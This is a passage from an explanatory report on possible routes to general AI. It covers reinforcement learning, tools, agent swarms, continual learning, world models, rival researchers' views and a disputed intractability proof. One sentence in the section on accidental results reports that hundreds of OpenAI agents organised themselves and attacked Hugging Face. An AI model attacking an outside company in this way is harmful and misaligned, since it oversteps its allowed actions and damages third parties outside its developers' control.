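Yue and colleagues don't claim to have found a permanent limit either. The models in their mathematics tests had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and one of the programming models had trained for only 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They call for longer training and for tasks in which a model acts, sees what happens and acts again. Reinforcement learning has discovered new strategies in Go, so the method itself doesn't rule out new abilities. The evidence so far suggests that short training runs on small models mostly make existing abilities more reliable, and that longer and more varied training may sometimes add new ones.

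This fits the view that pretraining supplies most of general intelligence, since reinforcement learning would then be expected to draw on abilities the model already has. Guo and colleagues say that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Reliability is also very valuable, because a model that is right on one attempt in twenty is useless to anyone who can't tell which attempt that was. But if Yue and colleagues are right about larger models too, reinforcement learning will stop producing improvements unless pretraining keeps improving, so the shortages of data and power that could limit pretraining could limit it too.

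### Tools and external memory

Some weaknesses of language models are easier to fix with tools than with more training. A calculator prevents arithmetic errors, a search engine supplies facts from after training ended, and a compiler checks whether a program runs. DeepSeek-R1 could not use any of these tools when its developers described it, but they expected to add tool use in the next version. Tools are now a standard part of commercial systems.

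The software that connects a model to its tools can also change much faster than the model. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* points out that a model is a single file of perhaps trillions of numbers, and even a minor update is a big project, whereas developers can improve the surrounding program a little at a time because it is ordinary software. That program can greatly affect results, including on ARC-AGI-3.

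External memory preserves what a model would otherwise lose between sessions. The programming company Cursor gave a group of agents a shared "field guide", a folder of notes with a strict length limit. Agents added surprising findings to it, and every new agent received it when it started. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how Cursor gave its agents the 835-page manual for the database program SQLite and asked them to rebuild the program without seeing its code. Every version of the new system passed the whole test suite. The notes were only one of several changes, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

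Notes work well for facts and decisions but much less well for skills. A colleague can write down that a client dislikes long emails, but not how to recognise a good melody. A model that reads its notes each morning still has to interpret them with the same abilities it had the day before.

### Many agents in parallel

A single agent can also lose track of a long job because it has to handle the overall goal and the current detail at once. Cursor dealt with this by having some agents plan and others carry out the plans. OpenAI has gone further by training its models to work together. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says models now sometimes train alongside other agents, with a shared objective and tools for sending messages. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents had taken 88 hours to solve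 a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such systems are a better route to AGI than one ever larger model. A single network that does many different tasks must use compromise parameters that are not ideal for any of them. Specialists avoid this compromise if the system sends each task to the right one. In the paper's mathematical comparison, the specialists' error falls far faster than the single network's as data increases. But the comparison assumes that the system chooses specialists almost perfectly and that the single network exploits none of the structure in its data. Large networks clearly do exploit it, because otherwise they could not learn language from a realistic amount of text.

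In October 2026, Naam argued that adding more agents mainly speeds up work, and that their ability to solve harder problems levels off quickly. He calculates that doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows as the square root of their number, 32 times as many if it grows as the number raised to the power 0.2, and 1,024 times as many at the power 0.1. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. Naam thinks the best evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse, although he wishes there were more of it.

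Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5 are consistent with this view. Increasing the number of agents from one to 10 produced the largest gain. When every group had two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time. Brown, who has an interest in promoting the method, said it deserved less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result. He gave most of the credit to the underlying model and said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well.

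Adding more agents can even make results worse. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report, describes a game in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of about 16 agents did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. This was a single artificial game, so the best number may be different for other tasks.

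Some evidence suggests that teams of agents offer more than speed. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams beat single agents on certain tests even when the single agents had ample time, and that only a team finished one of the tasks. The gain in speed also matters. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the output of OpenAI's groups of agents grows as their number raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, much as for human teams. If that held at larger scales, 100 agents would do 10 to 25 times the work of one. Output per agent would be low, but the group could still finish a year's project in weeks. Working faster would not give the agents an ability that none of them has, such as lasting learning.

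### Continual learning

Hassabis and Karpathy both identify continual learning as a missing capability, and nobody has yet made it work reliably for large general models. Developers can train a model further on new data, but this can damage what it learned earlier because its knowledge is spread across shared parameters. Gradient descent adjusts those parameters to reduce the error on the new examples, and nothing protects the earlier learning unless the old examples are included too. Mixing in old data helps, but it makes frequent updates expensive. A system that learned from its conversations would also have to select which ones to learn from, since some users are mistaken and others are malicious.

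Today's workarounds are notes, longer prompts and periodic retraining by the developer. An optimist can argue that together these may be good enough. A model that can learn in context from a year's worth of relevant documents might do a job as well as an employee who had lived through that year. This is a reasonable expectation for work that leaves a good written record. It seems more doubtful for AGI in the sense used here, which includes learning the full range of human tasks. Hassabis said that the problem "has not been cracked yet".

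Long-term planning and consistency are also unsolved. In *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, Sharma reports Hassabis's complaint that systems that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still get elementary mathematics wrong if the question is phrased a certain way. It isn't clear whether these problems need their own methods or whether a system that kept learning from its mistakes would overcome them.

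### Could AI systems find the missing methods?

If people don't know how to build the missing parts, AI systems might work it out. Automated research has already produced faster methods for multiplying matrices, which takes up much of the time in training a network. Genewein and colleagues also think it plausible that models already improve their successors by producing better training data. They note that algorithms have become more efficient largely through many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. AI agents would probably be good at finding small changes that a quick experiment can test.

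The laboratories' figures show that their staff use AI heavily. Anthropic says its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge, according to News India Times' *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence*. But writing code is only one part of research, and an engineer still has to decide what to build. At OpenAI, according to Naam's summary of the company's figures, tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. The models also needed human help on research tasks much shorter than those their programming test scores had suggested they could handle alone.

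Experiments take time and computing power, no matter how clever the experimenter is. Brown does not expect agents to speed up AI research a hundredfold soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that forecasts need to consider both how fast research effort grows and how fast people get better at using large amounts of it at once.

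Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. But general intelligence doesn't require a self-sustaining loop, which would need an endless supply of improvements. Hassabis's one or two breakthroughs only have to happen once, and human researchers would be working on them too. A modest speed-up from AI could bring them forward by years.

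It could also do very little if the missing idea is hard to recognise. Agents make the most progress on problems where they can check their progress along the way. A faster way to train a network can be tested in hours, while a method for learning over months may take months to test, and may look worse than the existing approach in small trials. Naam doubts that parallel agents will be nearly as good at conceptual breakthroughs as at searching through variations. No laboratory has yet reported that its systems found a working method for continual learning.

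### How accidental would the result be?

A system built this way would be less accidental, in the first sense of not being aimed at, than one that came from pretraining alone, because people chose to reward correct answers, connect a search engine and train agents together. But these choices also produce behaviour nobody aimed at. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers, and its model learned to check its work. OpenAI trained its models to cooperate, and in July 2026 hundreds of its agents organised themselves into teams and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

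Whether the second sense, of not being understood, applies depends on the part of the system. People can read the notes in an external memory and inspect the program that runs the tools. The mechanisms inside the model remain as obscure as before, because reinforcement learning adjusts the same billions of parameters by the same kind of procedure. DeepSeek's researchers could see the word "wait" becoming more common, but they couldn't tell from this what had changed inside the network. If an AI system discovered the missing method, its makers might not fully understand it either.

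Researchers can foresee results somewhat better when they add methods to scale. Guo and colleagues hypothesized that a model left free to find its own way of reasoning would develop new abilities, so they had hoped for the broad result, though they describe the "aha moment" as a surprise to them too. Hassabis can likewise say in advance that continual learning is missing, and researchers who have spent years looking for it won't be astonished if it arrives. They may still be surprised by when it arrives and what else it lets a model do.

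## The case for a different kind of learning system

Scaled-up systems with reinforcement learning, tools and memory are still built around a language model. Some researchers think AGI will need a different core. People often group these researchers together as sceptics, but they make three different claims. The mildest is that language models are insufficient, which leaves open the possibility that another kind of neural network might succeed. A stronger claim is that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks by gradient descent, is insufficient. The strongest is that nobody will build AGI without first understanding how intelligence works.

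| | Are language models insufficient? | Is deep learning insufficient? | Must understanding come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, deep-learning pioneer | Yes | No | No, though new concepts must |
| Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning | Yes | In its present form | No |
| François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize | Yes | Yes, it needs program search | No |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Yes | Yes, it needs symbols and rules | No |
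| Steven Byrnes, AI safety researcher | Yes | Probably | Partly: someone must find the brain's algorithm |
| David Deutsch, physicist | Yes, by implication | Yes, by implication | Yes |

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also counts LeCun's approach as deep learning, and says Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. Deutsch's 2012 argument predates today's language models, but it applies to any system whose makers have no theory of how it thinks.

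### Predicting abstractions instead of pixels

LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years as its chief AI scientist. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes the company he started, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which is developing world models. A world model is an internal representation of how things behave, which a machine can use to predict and plan.

LeCun thinks text is unusually easy to predict. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are a limited number of tokens. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says that nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. If a network must draw one picture and is penalized for squared error, it does best by drawing a blurred ball in the middle,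 even though the ball will never be there.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns what a camera sees into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a second network predicts the representation of something hidden or still to come. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a large version on video with patches removed. In simplified form, their loss is:

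L = | P(E(x), Δ) − E′(y) |

Here x is the video with patches missing, y is the full video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks which patches are missing. E′ is a copy of the encoder whose parameters are a running average of E's. Because the predictor doesn't have to reconstruct the missing patches, the encoder can leave out the position of every leaf on a tree, which nobody could predict, and keep the path of a moving object.

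With this approach, the encoder could give the same numbers for every video, and the predictions would be perfect even though the network had learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Assran and colleagues prevent it by not letting gradient descent adjust E′ directly. Other versions penalise the encoder if its representations don't spread out.

A machine with a world model that predicts the results of actions can plan by searching for the actions whose predicted result is closest to its goal. LeCun says a pure language model has no such search, because it only produces one token after another. He regards generating many answers and choosing the best as a very primitive form of search. He also wants machines to search among abstract representations, as he thinks people do, rather than among words.

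V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given pictures of the goal, it could make robot arms pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), an Italian report, gives a success rate of 65% to 80% on these tasks. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 planned each action in about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a system that predicted pixels. But the laboratories were controlled settings, and people supplied the intermediate goals for longer tasks.

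LeCun proposed in 2022 that a machine could find its own intermediate goals by using a stack of world models. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) built such a stack with him in *H-JEPA*. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below, and its predictions become goals for that lower level. In a simulated maze, the top level planned where a four-legged robot should go, and the bottom level worked out how to move its legs. The three-level system succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 18% for a single level, and needed less computation for planning.

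The upper levels kept the robot's position but lost most of the detail about its legs, which moved too quickly to predict far in advance. Nobody had specified which information mattered. This is the kind of abstraction LeCun hopes for, but it appeared only where some parts of a scene changed much faster than others, and there was little of it in simulated object-handling tasks. Adding a fourth level also lowered success in the maze to 63%. The three-level system did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

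These are small systems, and the results don't yet show that the approach leads to general intelligence. AMI has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reports that co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still in the research and building stage. AMI has announced no product or timetable.

Other world-model developers disagree with LeCun about leaving out the pictures. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, also predicts changes in an internal representation, but then turns them back into video. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), the video lets people compare the model's predictions with what really happens. A JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers that people can't check by eye.

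Some of LeCun's own predictions about language models have failed. In a 2022 podcast he said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within a year, language models were answering that question correctly. He has also argued that errors must pile up as a model writes. If each token has a chance e of going wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is:

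(1 − e)^n

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error, the chance that a 5,000-token answer is correct is less than 1%. This calculation assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check its work and revisit earlier steps.

LeCun can reply that such systems are no longer pure language models, and he says something close to this in *Learning Abstractions*. That reply makes his position easier to defend but less informative, because nearly every leading system now adds some other method to its language model. In September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence”* (2026). If OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is correct, searching in words can go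 much further than he suggested, at least in mathematics. His case is stronger for robots, which can't get a description of everything they need to predict.

### Learning from consequences

Sutton is more concerned with where a system's feedback comes from than with what it predicts. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he said that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it does something. A squirrel that misjudges a jump finds out at once, but a language model trains on text that was already written and doesn't respond to anything the model does. He thinks a system also needs a goal in the world, because otherwise nothing makes one action better than another.

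Sutton's own best-known method shows how a system could learn from its actions without waiting for the final result. Temporal-difference learning keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward will follow from each situation, and corrects it after every step:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation before the step, s′ is the one after it, r is any reward received on the way, α is the learning rate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, makes a move that brings no immediate reward, and then estimates its chance at 80%. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position from 0.5 to 0.53. Over many games, these corrections carry information about wins and losses back to the early moves.

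A machine that learned like this would have to keep learning throughout its life, and ordinary deep networks are bad at that. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler network would have achieved. The network had become worse at learning new tasks, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones. The researchers largely prevented the decline by regularly resetting a small number of little-used units to random values. Sutton's complaint is therefore partly about current deep learning practice, although his remedy here was a modest change to it.

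After the interview, Patel replied that imitation and experience work well together. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned from human games and then became superhuman through practice. Its successor AlphaZero became stronger without human games, so they weren't necessary, but they hadn't stopped AlphaGo from succeeding. Pretraining helps in an open-ended world, where starting from nothing would be much harder than in Go.

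Patel also pointed out that people learn difficult skills, such as hunting seals in the Arctic, largely by copying others. Sutton thought imitation was a small addition to learning by trial and error. That may be true of squirrels, but it seems hard to defend for people, who get their language and most of their knowledge from one another.

The success of reinforcement learning since 2024 partly fits Sutton's view, because a model learns from consequences when a program checks its answers. But it weakens his claim that language models are a bad place to start. He expects systems that learn from experience alone to overtake language models eventually. No such system has come close outside games and simulations, so his main prediction remains untested.

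### Intelligence as efficiency

For Chollet, the trouble began with how the field measures success. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy almost any skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew already, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differed from that experience. Leaving out the averages and weights, his formula for each task comes to:

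intelligence = skill × difficulty of generalisation / (priors + experience)

Priors are what a system already has when it starts a task, and experience is what it gains while learning the task. Suppose two systems reach the same skill in the same new game, and both have priors of 0.1. If one needs experience worth 0.1 and the other needs 0.7, the first scores four times as high, although a test of skill alone would rank them as equal.

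The definition also helps decide whether pretraining should count. Chollet measures both priors and experience by how much information they contain about the solution. A model therefore gets little credit for producing answers it has already seen, but it isn't penalized for having read millions of irrelevant pages. His definition thus penalizes language models less than the complaint that they need the whole internet would suggest. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the shortest possible program for each solution, and no general method can find that program. Chollet created the first ARC test, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, as a practical substitute.

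He proposes combining neural networks with program search. For a grid puzzle, the system would look for a short program, such as "reflect the picture, then recolour the largest shape", that turns every example input into the right output. Trying every program is impractical, because 100 possible operations give ten billion programs of five steps. If a neural network could narrow each step to five likely operations, only 3,125 programs would remain, and the system could run each one on the examples to check whether it works.

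*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) recalls Chollet's 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. His reasons were that leading laboratories had stopped publishing and that language models had drawn attention away from other ideas. Later that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on his original test, and he called it a genuine breakthrough. He suggested that the model was in effect searching through programs written in ordinary language. OpenAI described its reasoning models as language models trained with reinforcement learning. Both descriptions could be true, in which case training had produced the search without anyone building it in.

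OpenAI's Astra has since learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person needs, which is a more direct challenge because the test measures efficiency. Under his definition, Chollet could reply that the games cover a narrow range of tasks and that training on similar games would count as priors. The results weaken his doubts about language models more than they weaken his definition.

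### Symbols and rules

Marcus has been making a more specific objection since the 1990s. He thinks general reasoning needs variables and rules that apply whatever the variables stand for. Someone who has learned the rule "the output is the same as the input" can apply it to a number they have never seen.

In 1998 he tested whether a simple network could learn this rule. He trained it on binary numbers ending in 0, and the correct answer was always the number itself, such as 1010 for 1010. When given 1111, people who have seen a few such examples usually answer 1111, but the network's output was 1110.

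The update rule for gradient descent explains why. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. The last input digit was 0 in every example, so the slope was always 0 and the weights on that digit never changed. The output unit for the last digit learned to always give 0. The network had learned what to do with each digit separately, so what it learned about the first three did not carry over to the fourth.

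Babies seem to do better. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of made-up sentences such as "ga ti ga". They then played sentences made entirely of new syllables, some with the same pattern and others with a different one, such as "wo fe fe". The babies paid more attention to the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus concluded that they had learned a rule about variables. He wants AI to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI.

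Larger and differently designed networks have weakened this argument. A transformer can learn to copy any word from one place to another, which is much of what the 1998 network couldn't do. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer on a stream of small made-up languages, each with different rules. Without any built-in symbols, it learned to combine new words in new ways about as well as people did in the same experiment. It did worse on kinds of combination not covered in its training, so part of Marcus's objection remains.

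In March 2022 Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Language models have improved enormously since then, but he can point out that much of the improvement came from added methods. In 2025 he argued that reasoning models that write and run programs had vindicated neurosymbolic AI, because a programming language is a system of symbols and rules. He could make the same argument about the agents that rebuilt SQLite, since they could use a compiler and exact tests. But if a language model with a compiler counts as neurosymbolic AI, he no longer disagrees much with the people who expect scale plus tools to succeed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mathematical results are harder for him to explain this way, because the model had no tools.

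### A simple algorithm in the brain

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and people could discover. His evidence is that the brain already has it. The human genome is small, so the instructions for the brain's learning method can't be very complicated. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and people then invented farming, science and rockets without further changes to the brain's design. He adds that the cortex looks like one learning algorithm repeated many times.

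He thinks this algorithm depends far less on imitation than a language model does. A person who doesn't understand a remark will ask about it, rather than learning to repeat it in similar situations. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a full language created one together, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text would not start producing grammar.

This difference is why Byrnes expects general intelligence to arrive suddenly. Language models became useful early because they could absorb what people had already written. A brain-like system would have to work everything out, as AlphaZero did, and might look unimpressive until it was close to human level. Once AlphaZero reached that level, it needed very little extra work to go far beyond human players. Byrnes guesses that going from a system that seems promising to one that outperforms people at nearly everything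 might take at most 30 person-years of research and two years of elapsed time. He doesn't rule out that it could happen in a single training run. He thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

If he is right, general intelligence would be an accident in the sense that almost nobody foresaw when it would arrive. The researchers would still have been looking for it, using small experimental programs that attracted little attention.

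One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but replies that some simple ideas take a long time to find. Causal inference, the study of how to work out causes from data, was confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework. This example shows that a simple idea could remain undiscovered, but not that this is likely here.

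Critics have also objected that developers could combine a brain-like algorithm with imitation, by training it on text or attaching it to a language model. The system, they argue, would then become useful early and improve gradually. This seems the weakest point in Byrnes's case for sudden arrival, because companies would have strong reasons to try it. Another objection is that children get far more help from other people than the comparison with AlphaZero suggests, and no one has become a great inventor after growing up without human contact. Byrnes accepts that a programmer would have to give the system a good learning environment, but expects that to be easy.

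He says that language models will never be able to plan and found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, whatever anyone adds to them. One success would refute this. The agents of 2026 can finish large programming projects and, by OpenAI's account, solve famous mathematical problems, which is more than one might expect from a method that lacks the core of intelligence. But people still chose those projects and set them up, so the prediction has not yet been tested.

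### Explanations before engineering

Deutsch also thinks the missing idea could be small. In *Creative Blocks* (2012), he too noted how few genetic differences separate people from chimpanzees, and suggested that a single idea might be all that stands in the way of AGI. He was certain that AGI is possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process, including a brain. But he thought no one would get there by engineering alone, and compared the attempt to hoping that skyscrapers would learn to fly if people built them tall enough.

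Deutsch thinks the ability to create new explanations sets people apart. He rejects the idea that explanations come from extrapolating past experience. By the end of 1999, he had seen thousands of calendars, all with years beginning with 19, but he expected the next year to begin with 20 because he understood how calendars work. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise the guesses. Nobody can yet explain how a mind produces good guesses precisely enough to write a program that does it.

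He also argued that developers couldn't define the task by its results. Suppose someone wanted a program to explain dark matter. If the developers had a list of acceptable explanations, the program would not be creating a new one. If they had no list, they would need a theory of what makes a new explanation good, which they don't have.

Machine learning offers a way around part of this argument. A developer can reward any proof that a computer can verify, without knowing the proof beforehand. Explanations in physics are harder to reward this way because people judge them by more than whether their predictions are correct.

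Evolution is a bigger problem for Deutsch, since it produced human creativity without a theory of creativity. He could reply that evolution also works by variation and selection, and needed an extremely long time. But then understanding creativity would be a shortcut rather than a requirement, and a large enough computer search might also succeed.

In a public conversation in September 2025, Altman asked Deutsch whether he would change his mind if a future model worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it had done so. Deutsch said he thought he would. He has therefore accepted a test, although a very demanding one. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is the closest any system has come to meeting it, but people had already stated that problem precisely. A theory of quantum gravity would require new concepts as well as a proof.

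### How long a new approach might take

People sometimes conclude that if AGI needs a new approach, it must be far away. Alexander argues that this doesn't follow. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which says that if people have waited a years since the last breakthrough of some kind, the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next is:

a / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there would be a 25% chance of something equally important within three years. A breakthrough as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, would have a 25% chance of arriving within a little over five years. He adds that laboratories now have enough computing power to scale up a new method quickly.

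The rule is very crude, because the only thing it uses about the problem is how long people have waited. It also assumes that a single breakthrough would be enough. But it shows that AGI could arrive soon even if LeCun or Marcus is right about language models. It is less useful for Deutsch's missing theory, because nobody has yet had a breakthrough of that kind to start counting from.

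## The claim that learning from data cannot produce a human-like mind

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved mathematically that learning from data cannot produce a human-like mind in any realistic amount of time. If they are right, machine learning won't produce such a mind by accident or on purpose. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith went further in their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that no computer can reach human-level intelligence, however people program it. Deutsch, by contrast, is certain that a computer could be generally intelligent, although he wants a theory of creativity before anyone tries to build AGI.

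### A learning problem under ideal conditions

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. The difficulty is finding it. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia also has as many examples as needed of situations and what people do in them, all free of errors and bias. Real engineers have worse data, so if the problem is too hard for Ingenia, it should be too hard for them.

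In symbols, a situation s is a string of n ones and zeros, and a behaviour is another such string. The examples come from a distribution D, which sets how often each pair of situation and behaviour turns up. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a limit K, for which:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

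The left side is the probability that the program responds to a randomly drawn situation as a person might. |B_s|/|B| is the score from choosing behaviours at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat that score. The margin must be "non-negligible", which means that it may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. Ingenia only has to find such a program with probability δ(n), which must also be non-negligible.

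This is a very low bar. Suppose a quarter of all behaviours are appropriate in any given situation, n is 100 and d is 2. Random choice scores 25%, and Ingenia's program needs to score only 25.01%.

Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. If a method takes n² steps, going from n = 10 to n = 100 raises the number from 100 to 10,000. If it takes 2^n steps, the number goes from about 1,000 to about 10^30, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second 40 trillion years. Their result is that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, including many that people have tried and failed to solve quickly for decades. Nearly all computer scientists believe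 that no fast method for NP-hard problems exists, though nobody has proved it. An intractable problem may still be solvable when n is small.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Someone receives examples that pair a string of n bits, x, with a single bit, y. They also receive a promise that the source of the examples is either perfectly predictable or close to random. If it is predictable, an efficient program of length at most k gets y from x right every time. If it is close to random, no program of that length is right with a probability above:

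1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c))

Here c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 0.5 and n is 10,000, the second term is about 10^−30, so even the best short program does essentially no better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which kind of source it is.

A predictable source can be hard to tell from a random one, even though the two are very different. It can look random until someone finds the program behind it, just as an encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key.

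Now suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method that solved the original problem. Ingenia could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the appropriate behaviour, set K equal to k, and run the learning method on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program beats chance by a non-negligible margin, answer that the source is predictable. Otherwise, answer that it is close to random.

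If the source is close to random, no program of the permitted length can beat chance by enough to mislead Ingenia, provided the tests are long enough. If the source is predictable, each run has a non-negligible chance of finding a program that does better than guessing. If that chance is 1 in 100, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The whole procedure is still fast, even with the repeated runs and tests. Ingenia would therefore have a fast solution to a problem that Hirahara showed has none, so the learning method can't exist.

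Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like until someone tests it rigorously. They apply this to single capacities, such as language and reasoning, as well as to whole minds. They also think engineers could not get around the problem by training systems on each capacity separately and combining the results, because that would be a fast way to produce the whole, which they argue is impossible.

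Even if the argument were sound, it would not rule out all thinking machines, because it concerns only systems that must match human behaviour. A machine could do everything people can do but in a different way, and it would still count as AGI as defined here. AlphaZero, for example, didn't need to copy human players. Van Rooij and colleagues treat human-like and human-level AI as one target, but a proof about the first would not automatically cover the second.

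### Which data does the proof cover?

Guerzhoy (2024) raises the main objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He points out that D first means the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it means any distribution that a fast program could generate. Ingenia's learning method might work on human behaviour but fail on the sources in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there would be no contradiction.

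The proof does work for a method that must learn from every such distribution. But then it shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. One such function is a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so that nobody has a practical way to recover it. A program can easily generate examples of a hash function's output, but nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything similar. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to also have regularities.

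Guerzhoy applies the same proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to show that the proof must contain a mistake. If the photographs are the situations and the correct labels are the behaviours, the mathematics is unchanged, and it implies that learning to label the photographs is intractable. Yet a neural network did this well in 2012. A defender of the proof could reply that the network succeeded at an intractable task, so Guerzhoy adds a trivial one, learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would imply that this is intractable too.

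Language models pose a similar problem for the theorem. Chinchilla's loss corresponds to a probability of about 14% for the right next token, while random guessing among tens of thousands of tokens would be right far less than 0.1% of the time. Predicting text is only one kind of human behaviour, but the theorem was supposed to rule out even a slight improvement on chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that intractability is about what happens as situations become more complex, so success at any fixed size doesn't refute it. That is correct, but it also means that the theorem can't be used to predict the size at which real systems will stop improving.

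The mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is hard. Guerzhoy illustrates this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. No known method solves every such problem quickly, but a fast method exists when each condition involves only two variables. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires examining that list. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions.

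The proof assumes that a program generating human behaviour exists. A "learning method" that ignored its data and printed that program would solve the human case immediately. Nobody knows how to write such a method, so this doesn't help an engineer, but it shows why a proof of this kind must cover a whole class of distributions, not just one.

Van Rooij has stressed in response to criticism that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still allows much that no human would ever do, such as producing strings that break every rule of syntax.

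### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy doesn't rule out repairing the proof, but thinks this would face serious barriers. A proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of it, and nobody has one. Someone could instead try to prove that human behaviour is almost as varied as an arbitrary distribution. He says that would be a very interesting result, but van Rooij and colleagues don't prove this.

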